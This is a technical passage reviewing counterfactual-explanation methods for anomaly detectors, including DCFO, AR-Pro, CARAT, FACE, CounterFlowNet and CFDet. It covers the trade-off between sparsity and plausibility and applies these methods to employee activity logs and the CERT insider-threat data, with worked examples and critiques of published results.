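DCFO (Density-based Counterfactuals for Outliers) works only for LOF and uses the structure of its score, which jumps only when the set of relevant neighbours changes. Amico and colleagues therefore give every location a key, which lists the nearest neighbours the record would have there and the nearest neighbours of each of those. Locations with the same key form a region. Within a region the score is continuous, and they prove that it has a gradient almost everywhere.

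The search goes as follows:

1. Find the key of the flagged record and treat the neighbours it lists as fixed.
2. Use a gradient method that can handle constraints to find the nearest location where the score, calculated with those neighbours, is at or below the threshold. Put any location outside the region that the method tries along the way in a queue.
3. If the result has the same key, return it. The fixed neighbours were the right ones, so the score is correct.
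4. If the key is different, start again from the new location. If the search has already started from that region, take the next location from the queue instead.

The search doesn't have to map the whole space, which would take a lot of computation. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the threshold is 1.10 and the outlier scores 1.89. The first round ends in a different region with a score of 1.11, and the second reaches 1.10.

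However, DCFO does not always find the nearest counterfactual. For the worker who copied 5 gigabytes, the first round ends at 2.5, where the key is still the same, and the algorithm returns that answer without ever searching above 6.

Amico and colleagues tested DCFO on 50 public datasets, each with 16 to 53,940 records and 2 to 124 features. They compared it with EACE, BayCon and a simple baseline that moves the outlier to the position of the nearest unflagged record.

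| Method | Average validity | Mean distance, diabetes data | Mean distance, glass data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCFO | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Nearest unflagged record | 0.88 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| BayCon | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| EACE | 0.38 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

DCFO also ranked first for distance over all the datasets, by a statistically significant margin. The comparison wasn't quite even, because DCFO has the detector's scoring formula built in, while BayCon and EACE can work with other detectors. But the result shows how much a search gains from knowing the detector.

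The baseline can fail even though it copies a record that the detector did not flag. LOF depends on where all the records are, so moving one record also changes the densities around its new neighbours. In an example with ten records, the outlier and the normal record it was moved to match both ended up with a score of 1.56, above the threshold of 1.5. An explanation of an LOF result can therefore be wrong when it tells someone that their record would have been fine if it had matched a particular colleague's.

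Two popular methods produced no valid counterfactuals for LOF. The tested version of DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals at once, relies on gradients. FACE looks for a path to the other class through regions with many records, and an isolated outlier usually has no such path.

### Repairing a record with a generative model

Another approach is to train a model to produce normal records and use it to rewrite the flagged one. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does this with a diffusion model trained only on normal data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.

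AR-Pro requires a detector whose score is a sum of separate scores for the features, possibly plus a correction term. An autoencoder qualifies, because its score adds up the squared errors of the features. So does a language model that averages −log *p* over the pieces of a text. Features whose own score passes a cut-off form the anomalous part of the record, and the rest is the normal part. Ji and colleagues then define four properties of a good repair:

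- The total score is lower than before.
- The normal part of the record stays nearly the same.
- The score of the anomalous part is lower than before.
- The score of the normal part does not rise by more than a set tolerance.

At every step, the method removes some noise, nudges the record to improve these properties, and overwrites the normal part with a suitably noisy copy of the original. The final record should therefore differ from the original mainly in the anomalous part.

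None of the four properties requires the score to fall below the threshold. In the circle example, moving the record from (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2) cuts the score from 25 to 16 and satisfies all four, but the detector still flags the record. The method also repairs only features that pass their individual cut-offs, so it may find nothing to repair when many features are each slightly off.

Ji and colleagues tested AR-Pro on photographs of manufactured goods and on sensor readings from industrial systems. The nudges improved measures of the four properties by an average of 84.27% for images and 60.03% for sensor data, compared with the same kind of diffusion model without them. In a separate test, they used a threshold set from normal data to check whether the repairs counted as normal. For images, 99.26% did. For sensor data, 95.33% did, compared with 2.67% without the nudges. However, the steps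 do not guarantee any of the properties, and the nudges make the method slower. With one of the two sensor detectors, the nudges also made the repairs less similar to the original.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu use diffusion to generate counterfactuals for tabular network traffic data. Their method adds noise to the flagged record and then removes it, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the "harmless" class and an L1 term keeps it close to the original. This takes 2,500 steps, so they also train a faster model to approximate the first in 250 steps. Their classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, so the counterfactual does have a second class as its target.

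| Dataset | Features | DiCE | Diffusion with 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 34 | 99% valid, 33 features changed, 2.1 s | 100% valid, 18 features changed, 0.9 s |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 32 | 4% valid, 4 features changed, 2.8 s | 99% valid, 16 features changed, 1.7 s |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 49 | 100% valid, 4 features changed, 36 s | 100% valid, 31 features changed, 0.5 s |

Diffusion is the more dependable of the two, but it changes at least half of the features, so its explanations are long. DiCE did very well on the third dataset but almost always failed on the second, so a good result on one set of logs is weak evidence about another. FACE took more than six minutes per record on the first dataset and produced no valid counterfactuals. VCNet, the fastest method, took a few millionths of a second, and its counterfactuals were valid 93% to 97% of the time. But it must be trained together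 with the classifier, so a company can't simply add it to a detector it already uses.

The journal version, *Novel Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Intrusion Detection Using Diffusion Models* (2025), also turns the counterfactuals into filtering rules by training a decision tree to separate attack records from their harmless counterparts. On a type of attack absent from the classifier's training data, these rules let no attack records through, while a rule derived from ordinary training data let 4.9% through.

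### Records made only of categories

Some records contain only categories. A shipping record, for instance, may list a shipper, a product code, a port and a carrier. There is no gradient to follow from one port to another, and switching to one port is no smaller a change than switching to any other. *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection* (Datta, Chen and Ramakrishnan, 2022) introduces CARAT, a method for such data.

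CARAT first finds the entries that don't fit the rest of a flagged record. To do this, Datta and colleagues alter entries in normal records at random and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to recognise which ones they altered. The network then estimates how likely each entry in the flagged record is, given the others. CARAT replaces every entry with a probability below 0.5, or the least likely one if none is that low. The replacements come from values that tend to occur with the rest of the record, such as ports that suit the product and the carrier. CARAT runs every combination of replacements through the detector and keeps those with the least anomalous scores.

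The researchers tested CARAT on five sets of import and export records with artificial errors inserted. CARAT made the right choice about whether to change a field 92% to 98% of the time, and 84% to 98% of its proposals were less anomalous than the original record. Being less anomalous is a weaker test than validity, because a record can become less anomalous and still be above the threshold. The researchers chose the weaker test because thresholds depend on the application and are hard to set.

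When CARAT was run on the most anomalous 1% of the test records, without artificial errors, only 46% to 77% of its proposals improved on the original. An artificial error replaces a correct entry that can be restored, but a real shipment may simply be unusual, and CARAT seems to be worse at making such a record look normal.

One rival method was to try every possible replacement of a single entry. All of its final proposals were less anomalous than the original, but it was worse at choosing the right field. The first dataset has 8 fields and 6,353 possible entries, so this search takes about 6,000 trials. Changing two fields at once would take roughly 18 million if the entries were evenly spread over the fields. The one-field search is still worth running because it can prove that no one-field counterfactual exists, which the more sophisticated methods cannot do.

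### What the methods need

| Method | Access to the detector | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradients | None, or enough to scale the features | Small |
| EACE | Outputs only | Records for the density term | Many trials |
| BayCon | Outputs only | Records for feature ranges and a final check | Many trials, especially with many features |
| DCFO | LOF and its settings | All the records that LOF uses | Repeated searches for neighbours |
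| AR-Pro | Separate feature scores and gradients | Normal records for training | Training, then many steps per record |
| Diffusion for network traffic | Gradients | Harmless and attack records for training | Training, then 0.5 to 1.7 seconds per record |
| CARAT | Scores only | Normal records for training | Training, then a trial of each combination |

In staff monitoring, the normal records are colleagues' activity logs. The employer has them, but an outside auditor or the flagged person usually doesn't, and without them can't use most of these methods. Someone who can only submit records and see the result has to look for a counterfactual by trial and error.

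A search can return nothing because it failed to find a counterfactual or because none exists. If the search may change every feature, the first is nearly always the reason, because for most detectors any unflagged record is a counterfactual. The software can then fall back on the nearest unflagged record, though with LOF it has to test that record first. If some features are fixed, there may be no counterfactual to find. In the circle example, with nights fixed at 4, no number of files clears the alert. When Amico and colleagues fixed up to half of the features at random, DCFO's average validity fell from 1.00 to 0.87, and BayCon's was 0.73. These averages do not separate failed searches from cases with no solution. The difference matters to a reviewer because a failed search does not show that the detector would have kept the alert whatever the number of files.

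## Sparsity against plausibility

Sparsity and plausibility often conflict because many features of people's activity rise and fall together. A worker who opens many files usually copies many too, so an explanation that lowers only one of these numbers may describe a worker unlike anyone in the company.

### Counting changes

Sparsity is the number of features, or log entries in a sequence, that differ between the flagged record and the counterfactual. The size of a change doesn't matter, so reducing the number of copied files from 150 to 149 counts as one change, and so does reducing it to zero.

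Amgoud and Cooper describe two ways to ask for few changes. Some methods look for a set of changes in which every change is needed, while others look for the smallest possible number of changes. Suppose an alert clears if night logins fall, or if emails and web visits both fall. Lowering emails and web visits meets the first, weaker requirement, because neither change is enough alone, but it isn't the smallest set, because lowering night logins takes only one change.

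Published sparsity figures are not always comparable. For some datasets, *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of features that stay the same (higher is better), and for others the share that change (lower is better). It also doesn't count a numerical feature as changed if the change is smaller than 5% of the feature's range.

### Measuring plausibility

Plausibility is harder to define, and researchers use several measures:

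- Density is an estimate of how common records are around a given point. A kernel density estimate, for example, places a small bump over every real record and adds up the bumps.
- The distance to the nearest real record is simpler. The strictest version accepts only real records. A variant in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) counts how many of a counterfactual's nearest neighbours have the desired label.
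- The local outlier factor (LOF) can score a counterfactual just as it scores a flagged record, and a value near 1 is normal.
- The Mahalanobis distance from the average record shows how unusual a record is, given how the features vary together.

These measures can disagree. Suppose half of a company's staff never work at night and the other half work about 20 nights a month. A record with 10 nights is about average, so its Mahalanobis distance is near zero, although nobody works 10 nights. The distance to the nearest real record would show that the record is unrealistic. But that distance can also mislead, because a record can be close to one unusual employee's record and far from everyone else's.

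Reviewers have reason to want both properties. A sparse explanation is quick to read and shows them which logs to open first, and a plausible one gives them an ordinary record to compare with the flagged one. The analysts Graham and colleagues surveyed valued both kinds of information, though they were not asked about counterfactuals. Plausible records are also preferable on technical grounds. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that classifiers tend to be less reliable where there are few records, so the output for a strange record may be an accident.

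### One change or two

Suppose a detector uses the number of files a worker opened and the number they copied. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and their correlation is 0.9. The detector adds the two standardised values and flags any total above 3. It flags a worker at (3, 3), whose total is 6.

Bringing the total down to 3 takes a total change of 3, however the explanation divides it between the features. It can lower only the copied files, which gives (3, 0), or lower both numbers equally, which gives (1.5, 1.5). With a correlation of 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a record (*a*, *b*) from the average is

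*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

where 1.8 is twice the correlation and 0.19 is 1 minus its square. If the data follow a normal distribution, *D*² also determines what share of workers are at least as unusual.

| Record | Features changed | *D*² | Workers at least as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the original | – | 9.5 | 1 in 114 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 47.4 | 1 in 19 billion |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 2.4 | 31 in 100 |

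Real activity counts are not normally distributed, so "1 in 19 billion" is not a reliable estimate. Still, the one-change explanation describes behavior much more unusual than the behavior it explains. Among workers who open as many files as this one, the average for copied files is 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 0 is more than six standard deviations below average for that group. A reviewer might conclude that the worker should have opened all those files and copied only an average number, but almost no colleague does that.

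The conflict depends on the correlation between the two features. If they were uncorrelated, *D*² would be 18 for the original and 9 for (3, 0), so the one-change record would be less strange than the original. In this example, the one-change record is stranger only when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

The strange record, (3, 0), also reveals a weakness in the detector, which adds the two numbers and ignores the correlation between them. It flags a record with a *D*² of 9.5 but not this one, which has a *D*² of 47.4. That makes (3, 0) useful to someone testing the detector, even if it misleads a reviewer. A detector that used *D*² as its anomaly score, with a threshold of 5.99, would flag (3, 0), since 95% of normal records score below that threshold. Changing one feature of the original record would not clear its alert, because the lowest score this can reach is 9, at (3, 2.7).

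### Penalties and limits

A method can settle the conflict by penalising the loss of each property and minimising the total penalty. In the example, the total could be the number of changed features plus a weight times *D*². With a weight of 0.02, the total is 1.95 for one change and 2.05 for two, so the method returns (3, 0). With a weight of 0.03, the total is 2.42 for one change and 2.07 for two, so it returns (1.5, 1.5). The explanation switches when the weight passes about 0.022, and a reviewer who sees only the result can't tell that it depended on the weight.

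DACE (Distribution-Aware Counterfactual Explanations) uses a cost function of this type. According to *FOCUS* (2019), it adds the squared Mahalanobis distance between the original and the changed record to a weighted LOF term. The distance measures how unusual the change is, and the LOF measures how isolated the changed record is. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) builds on the same combination for credit decisions. However, DACE is demanding to compute. In every setting *FOCUS* tested, DACE found counterfactuals for only some records, and it could not handle large models made of decision trees.

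A hard limit is easier to explain to a reviewer. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) discards every candidate that LOF marks as an outlier, then chooses among the rest with a weighted penalty for the changes. In the files example, a limit of 5.99 on *D*² would allow only records between (1.93, 1.07) and (1.07, 1.93) on the line where the total is 3. The software could then correctly report that no plausible explanation changes only one feature, which is more informative than a weighted total. However, a strict limit may leave no counterfactual at all, and someone still has to choose the limit.

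### Paths and templates from real records

FACE avoids invented records. It returns a real record and also requires a path to it through other real records. Poyiadzi and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Treat every record as a point and connect points that are close together.
2. Give each connection a cost, which is its length times −log of the density at its midpoint.
3. Remove connections that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
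4. Among the real records that have the desired prediction and lie in a dense enough area, return the one with the cheapest path.

The logarithm gives steps through low-density areas more weight. A step of length 1 has a weight of 0.7 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01. Four steps of length 1 through the denser area have a total weight of 2.8, while one jump of length 2 through the nearly empty area has a weight of 9.2, so FACE selects the longer route. Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates, both in dense areas. They recommend the more distant one because only that one has a dense path leading to it.

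The path helps someone who has to make the change gradually, but a reviewer needs only the final record. FACE also tends to fail for isolated outliers, as it did in the LOF tests by Amico and colleagues.

FACE does not limit the number of features it changes either. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) reports that it changed an average of 5.5 of 9 features in a set of census records. FACE can also require a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation stores an entry for every pair of records, and therefore runs FACE on a sample. A company with 1,000 workers and 500 days of logs would have up to 500,000 daily records, which would require up to 250 billion entries.

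Another approach uses a real neighbour as a template. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) describes a method called NICE, which copies values one at a time from the nearest record with the desired prediction. The combination may be unrealistic even though every copied value is real. Suppose the nearest unflagged colleague of the worker at (3, 3) is at (−0.1, 0). Copying the number of opened files gives (−0.1, 3), which has a total of 2.9 and clears the alert. If the method stops there, the result has a *D*² of 50, which makes it more unusual than either the worker or the colleague.

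Removing unnecessary changes afterwards can have the same effect. As a final step, Isa and colleagues restore each changed feature to its original value and keep the restoration if the prediction still holds. In 60 test records, their method changed 2.37 features on average with this step and more than twice as many without it. In the files example, though, the same step would turn an exactly average record, (0, 0), into (3, 0) or (0, 3). Their benchmark is also weak evidence, because the paper gives its dataset size as both 312 and 500 patients.

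### Training for both properties

CounterFlowNet learns to generate counterfactuals that balance sparsity and plausibility. It builds each one step by step, choosing a feature, then a new value for it, and then whether to stop. The network learns to produce each finished record with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward is the product of four terms, for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, each raised to a power that sets its importance.

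These powers determine how sparsity trades off against plausibility. The sparsity part is 1 for a single changed feature and falls by a factor of 2.7 for each further one. The plausibility part falls by the same factor each time the LOF rises by 1. (This assumes software that reports the LOF as a negative number. With positive values, the printed formula would give every record the full reward.) In most tests with numerical features, Furman and colleagues set the powers to 0.8 for sparsity and 0.4 for plausibility, and applied the sparsity part only to categorical features. Changing one more categorical feature then lowers the reward as much as raising the LOF from 1 to 3, and 3 is twice the common threshold for an outlier.

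The results fit these settings. The table compares CounterFlowNet with a version of DiCE that starts from existing records. It combines the paper's separate figures for numerical and categorical features into one count and converts the LOF from a logarithmic scale.

| Dataset | Features | DiCE: changes | DiCE: LOF | CounterFlowNet: changes | CounterFlowNet: LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 12 | 2.4 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 1.22 |
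| Bank marketing | 16 | 5.3 | 1.12 | 4.7 | 1.23 |
| Credit card default | 23 | 11.3 | 1.27 | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 3.4 | 1.27 |
| Lending Club | 12 | 7.1 | 1.03 | 4.0 | 1.23 |

CounterFlowNet makes fewer changes than DiCE on four of the five datasets but has a worse LOF on all five. The reduction comes entirely from numerical features, since CounterFlowNet changes more categorical features than DiCE on every dataset. Its LOF is still below the usual threshold of 1.5, so the loss of plausibility seems modest.

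However, a good average LOF can hide impossible records. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a low income for a 25-year-old man, and both counterfactuals change his relationship status to "Wife" but leave his sex as "Male".

FCx addresses this by adding explicit rules, such as that a person who gains more education must also become older. It trains a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new records, to minimise a weighted sum of seven penalties. These include penalties for the size and number of the changes, the LOF and violations of the rules. Another penalty discourages changes that break statistical relationships an algorithm found in the data. An employer could add similar rules for activity logs, such as that nobody copies files on a day without a logon.

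On the Adult census data, which has 9 features, the two versions of FCx changed 4.7 and 4.6 features on average, with LOFs of 1.11 and 1.23. All their counterfactuals were valid. A version of DiCE that searches at random changed 3.5 features and had a better LOF of 1.03. But only 12% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule about education and age, compared with 83% for the version of FCx trained on that rule. On a larger census dataset with 41 attributes, FCx changed 9 to 11 features, with LOFs of 1.9 and 6.8.

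The LOF figures for FCx are weak evidence of plausibility. Markou and colleagues calculate LOF by comparing the generated counterfactuals with each other, not with real records, so a method that produced many similar but unrealistic records would score close to 1. This may also explain why FACE has a poor LOF of 2.34 on the Adult data even though it returns real records.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the explanation method. Counterfactuals are generated during training, and the model is penalised if they differ from real records in the target class. This reduced the implausibility of the counterfactuals by up to 90%. A detector trained in a similar way might learn that (3, 0) is not normal, which would also make it more accurate. But the one-change explanation would no longer be valid, and a company that buys a finished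 detector can't retrain it.

### Which kind people learn from

None of these measures shows whether people understand a detector better with sparse or with plausible explanations. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports an experiment on a related question, whether people learn more from the closest counterfactuals or from plausible ones. In each of 12 rounds of a game, participants fed a pack of imaginary aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. Growth depended on plant 2, but only if participants also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

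After every two rounds, participants saw choices that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the model's training data. The researchers treated these as plausible and expected the second group to learn more.

The opposite happened, at least in the game. Of the 100 participants, 74 passed the quality checks. Among those 74, the group given the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, but the difference over all rounds was not significant. The groups rated the explanations about equally helpful.

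The results were less clear when participants had to say which plants mattered. The group with plausible counterfactuals classified an average of 3.2 of the 5 plants correctly, significantly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The other group averaged 2.9, which was not significantly different from guessing or from the first group's score. People can apparently learn to make better choices without being able to name the reasons, which a reviewer would need to justify a decision.

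The experiment could not show the main benefit of plausibility. In office logs, the reason to prefer plausible records is that they reflect which values go together. The researchers drew their training data at random from a dataset containing every combination of plants in equal numbers, so the plants were essentially uncorrelated and a "plausible" combination was just one that happened to be in the sample. Seeing it taught participants nothing about which values go together. The participants were also novices in an invented world, not analysts who know what ordinary work looks like.

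Kuhl and colleagues called for larger follow-up studies, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later evidence is about preferences rather than learning. In the pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual chosen by proximity in only 64% of cases.

### A trial on insider-threat data

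In *Balancing Explainability Strength and Privacy in Counterfactual Explanations for Insider Threat Detection*, Azam, Loukas and Panaousis tested a version of this trade-off on release r6.2 of the CERT data. They trained a neural network and an ensemble classifier to label users as malicious or benign. The features included personality scores, file copying (during work, after hours and at weekends), and visits to suspicious, cloud-storage and job-search sites. They then generated counterfactuals for 30 users whom the model had labelled malicious. Release r6.2 contains only five insiders, so if the 30 users were all different people, at least 25 were false alarms.

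They wanted to protect privacy, since a rare combination of values might reveal something about an individual. They gave each counterfactual an atypicality score between 0 and 1 and added random noise to the changes to bring the score below a chosen limit. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed 1.7 features per explanation, and its counterfactuals had an average score of 0.25. With the noise and a limit of 0.05, the number of changes rose to 2.2 and the score fell to 0.05. Taken at face value, this agrees with the files example, because the more typical records required half a change more.

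Azam and colleagues describe the atypicality score as the distance of the counterfactual from the average user, but their formula uses only the difference between the counterfactual and the original. A small change to a very unusual record therefore gets a good score. In the files example, a worker at (3, 0.5) could clear the alert by moving to (2.75, 0.25). The new record has a *D*² of 34, but the change has a *D*² of only 0.07 and an atypicality score of 0.03, which is within the strictest limit.

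The paper's worked example also contradicts its definition of the score. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable falls below the observed *D*², since *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution for normally distributed data. For two features and a limit of 0.05, *D*² may be at most 0.10, but the paper uses 5.991, the value for a limit of 0.95. It reports a score of 0.0438 for a *D*² of 5.064, but the definition gives 0.92, far above the 0.05 limit.

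This error could reverse the main result. The 5.991 cutoff would be correct if the score were the probability of a larger value, and the paper refers to a "tail probability" at one point. A low score would then indicate an unusual change, and the fall from 0.25 to 0.05 would mean that the explanations had become less typical. That reading fits the rise in the average change per feature from 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations, since random noise makes a change larger on average. The published numbers are not enough to tell which reading is right without seeing how the code calculates the score.

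The paper also does not report how many counterfactuals were still valid after the noise, so the classifier might have labelled some of the altered records malicious again. With the limit set at 0.05, the scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so some users must have been above the limit, although the paper says its method consistently satisfied it.

The one explanation printed in full changes a user's classification from malicious to benign by raising weekend file copying from 0.0 to 1.0 and lowering after-hours visits to cloud-storage sites from 1.0 to 0.9. Yet Azam and colleagues describe the first change as a reduction. They may have swapped the two values in the table, or the classifier, trained on so few insiders, may have learned to treat more weekend copying as a sign of innocence. Running both records through the classifier would settle the question, but a reviewer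 who read only the description would have no reason to check.

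## Counterfactuals for sequences of user activity

A row of numbers can change only in its values. A log can also lose an entry, gain one or have its entries in a different order, so "as little as possible" needs a new definition. Suppose a detector has flagged this evening session:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:02 | Logon |
| 21:10 | Email sent |
| 21:31 | USB drive inserted |
| 21:34 | File copied to USB drive |
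| 21:35 | File copied to USB drive |
| 21:50 | Logoff |

### Edits to a log

The five basic edits to a log are deleting an entry, replacing it, inserting a new one, swapping the order of two entries and moving an entry to another time. Edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one log into another. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, counts each deletion, insertion or replacement as one edit. Swapping two neighbouring entries then takes two edits, although some versions count it as one.

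A simpler measure compares two logs position by position and counts the mismatches. It works for replacements but exaggerates the size of deletions. Deleting the email from the session moves every later entry up one place, so the new log differs from the old one in four positions.

Several edits might each clear the alert:

| Edit | Number of edits | Apparent reason for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Delete both copies | 2 | The worker copied files |
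| Change the destination of both copies to a shared company drive | 2 | The files left the company's systems |
| Move the session to the afternoon | 6, or 1 if moving a whole session counts as one edit | The worker was working late |
| Insert an approval before the copies | 1 | The worker lacked permission |

All four explanations could be true of the same detector, but the first suggests that the worker took files they had no need for, while the third suggests that they did ordinary work at an odd hour. A reviewer would open the files in the first case and check the rota in the third. Which explanation the reviewer sees can depend on how the software counts edits. If moving the session counts as six edits, deleting the copies is the smaller change, and the reviewer may never learn that a different hour would have been enough.

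The encoding also limits the choice of counterfactual. In Cai and colleagues' encoding, moving the session changes all six numbers. But if a detector's input includes only the type of activity, moving the session cannot clear the alert.

Most methods allow only one kind of edit, partly because the number of possible edits grows so fast. A sequence of 20 entries has about a million possible sets of deletions, but only 1,350 of them remove three entries or fewer. With 100 types of activity, there are 1.9 million ways to replace two entries.

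### Replacing entries

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains an alert by finding a similar record that the detector classifies as normal and reporting the differences. For logs, it works with DeepLog, which flags an entry whose predicted probability is too low. DeepAID replaces log entries but never deletes them.

An improbable entry can have two causes. The entry itself may be odd, or the earlier entries may have led the detector to predict something else. DeepAID chooses between these with a test that has two conditions:

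1. Small changes to the earlier entries would barely raise the probability of the last one.
2. The detector gave a high probability to some other last entry.

If both conditions hold, DeepAID replaces the last entry with the most probable one and stops. Otherwise it keeps the last entry and replaces earlier ones until the last one becomes probable enough.

Suppose the alert in the evening session is about the second copy. After the first copy, the detector assigned a probability of 0.7 to removing the USB drive and 0.01 to copying another file. If changing the earlier entries barely raises the second copy's probability, the explanation is that removing the drive after one file would have avoided the alert. If changing them does raise it, DeepAID might replace the email with the start of a backup program, after which repeated copying is normal. This second explanation attributes the alert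 to the missing backup program rather than the number of files copied. Someone has to set the cut-offs for both conditions, and that choice can determine which explanation the reviewer gets.

Replacing an entry to clear one alert can also cause another, because DeepLog uses each entry to predict the ones that follow.

### Removing entries: CFDet

CFDet uses only deletion. The preprint *Fine-grained Anomaly Detection in Sequential Data via Counterfactual Explanations* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to find the malicious entries in a flagged sequence. The version Cheng and colleagues published in 2024 presents it as a way to explain the alert.

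The detector is Deep SVDD, which measures how far a point is from a centre. An LSTM network turns each sequence into a point by processing one entry at a time and updating a running summary. The summary after the last entry is the point.

A second LSTM then estimates the probability that each entry is anomalous. It produces a mask, a list with a 1 for each entry whose probability is at least 0.5 and a 0 for every other entry. The entries marked 1 are removed and form the explanation, and the remaining entries form the counterfactual. For the evening session, the mask 0 0 0 1 1 0 removes the two copies. Since this network also reads forwards, its output for the USB drive entry can't depend on whether any copying followed.

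CFDet trains the second network to minimise the sum of four terms:

- **Normality** is the squared distance of the kept part from the centre, ‖*r*₊ − *c*‖².
- **The triplet term** is max(‖*r*₊ − *c*‖² − ‖*r*₋ − *c*‖² + *m*, 0), where *r*₋ is the point for the removed part. It falls to zero once the removed part is further from the centre than the kept part by at least the margin *m*.
- **Continuity** counts the switches between kept and removed entries and penalises any above a set number. It favours removing a single block, because an attack often leaves consecutive entries.
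- **Sparsity** counts the removed entries and penalises any above a set number.

The last three terms also have weights. The table below applies the formula to the evening session, using invented distances. The whole session scores 9, and the threshold is 4. The margin and weights are all 1, and the formula allows two switches and two removals without penalty.

| Removed entries | Score of kept part | Score of removed part | Normality | Triplet | Continuity | Sparsity | Total |
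|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| USB insertion and both copies | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Email and second copy | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Removing the two copies is enough to clear the alert, since the rest scores 3. But CFDet's objective favours removing the USB insertion as well, because the normality term rewards a shorter distance to the centre even below the threshold. The explanation can therefore be longer than necessary. A counterfactual can also be invalid, because no term requires the kept part to score below the threshold. Cheng and colleagues plot a random sample of sequences in which the kept parts lie near the centre, but they do not report how many of the kept parts score below the threshold.

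A mask contains only zeros and ones, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. CFDet instead uses policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. It treats each decision to keep or remove an entry as an action, and the reward is the negative of the four terms' total. Over many trials, the network becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to a high reward.

Training needs no labels, but it needs many alerts because the network learns from the flagged sequences themselves. The CERT experiment had about 33,000 flagged sequences. A company with a few dozen alerts a month would probably have too few. It could instead test every set of up to three deletions, which takes 1,350 runs of the detector for a 20-entry sequence. If deleting three or fewer entries can stop the detector from flagging the sequence, this search is certain to find the smallest set that does so.

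### Results on the CERT data

Cheng and colleagues cut the simulated employees' activity into sequences of 20 entries, starting a new one every 10 entries. The test data contained 572,560 normal and 52,033 anomalous sequences, and the anomalous ones had 2.3 malicious entries on average. They checked whether each method picked out the entries labeled as malicious. The table gives the published results for the flagged sequences.

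| Method | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAID | DeepLog | 66% | 39% | 49% |
| Attention weights | Deep SVDD | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Shapley values | Deep SVDD | 61% | 92% | 73% |
| CFDet | Deep SVDD | 99% | 91% | 95% |

CFDet and Shapley values find almost the same share of the malicious entries, about two in a typical flagged sequence, but Shapley values also pick out one or two harmless entries, while CFDet picks out almost none. With OC4Seq, a detector that also scores shorter stretches of each sequence, CFDet's F1 score was 94%, and the scores for attention and Shapley values both fell to 36%.

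The comparison favours CFDet in one respect, because its sparsity term includes an expected number of malicious entries, while the Shapley method picked out every entry with a positive value. A fairer test would have limited the Shapley method to the two or three entries with the highest values.

The task may also have been unusually easy. The detector had a precision of 100.00% and a recall of 63.77% in all five runs, and separately trained neural networks rarely produce such identical results. A plausible reason is that the detected sequences contain something that never occurs in normal ones, which would also make the malicious entries easy to find.

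The size of the test set is also puzzling. With about 40,000 activities per employee, the five insiders that the paper reports would produce about 20,000 sequences in total, fewer than half the number it counts as anomalous.

An entry can have a large effect on a detector's score without being the one a reviewer needs to find. *Seeing the Needle in the Haystack* (Wong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effect on the score and agreement with the labels for LogMILP, a detector that gives each log entry an attention weight. On logs from the BlueGene/L supercomputer, blanking out the highest-weighted entry clearly lowered the anomaly score in 97% of anomalous sequences. But the three highest-weighted entries included only 35% of the truly anomalous entries they could have included.

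The 97% is partly a result of training. Wong and colleagues changed the detector to fit the explanation by adding a training penalty whenever blanking out the detector's top entry failed to lower the score enough. Without that penalty, the figure was 4.6%.

### The preset number and the missed sequences

The sparsity term requires an advance estimate of how many entries in a sequence are anomalous. On the CERT data, accuracy fell as Cheng and colleagues raised this estimate. A low estimate suits CERT, where 12% of the entries in anomalous sequences are malicious, but in the BlueGene/L logs the share is 86%, or about 17 entries out of 20. One company may have both kinds of case, such as an insider who copies two files and another who spends an evening searching a colleague's computer. If an explanation highlights two entries, the reviewer can't tell whether only those two were responsible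 or the setting kept a third from being highlighted.

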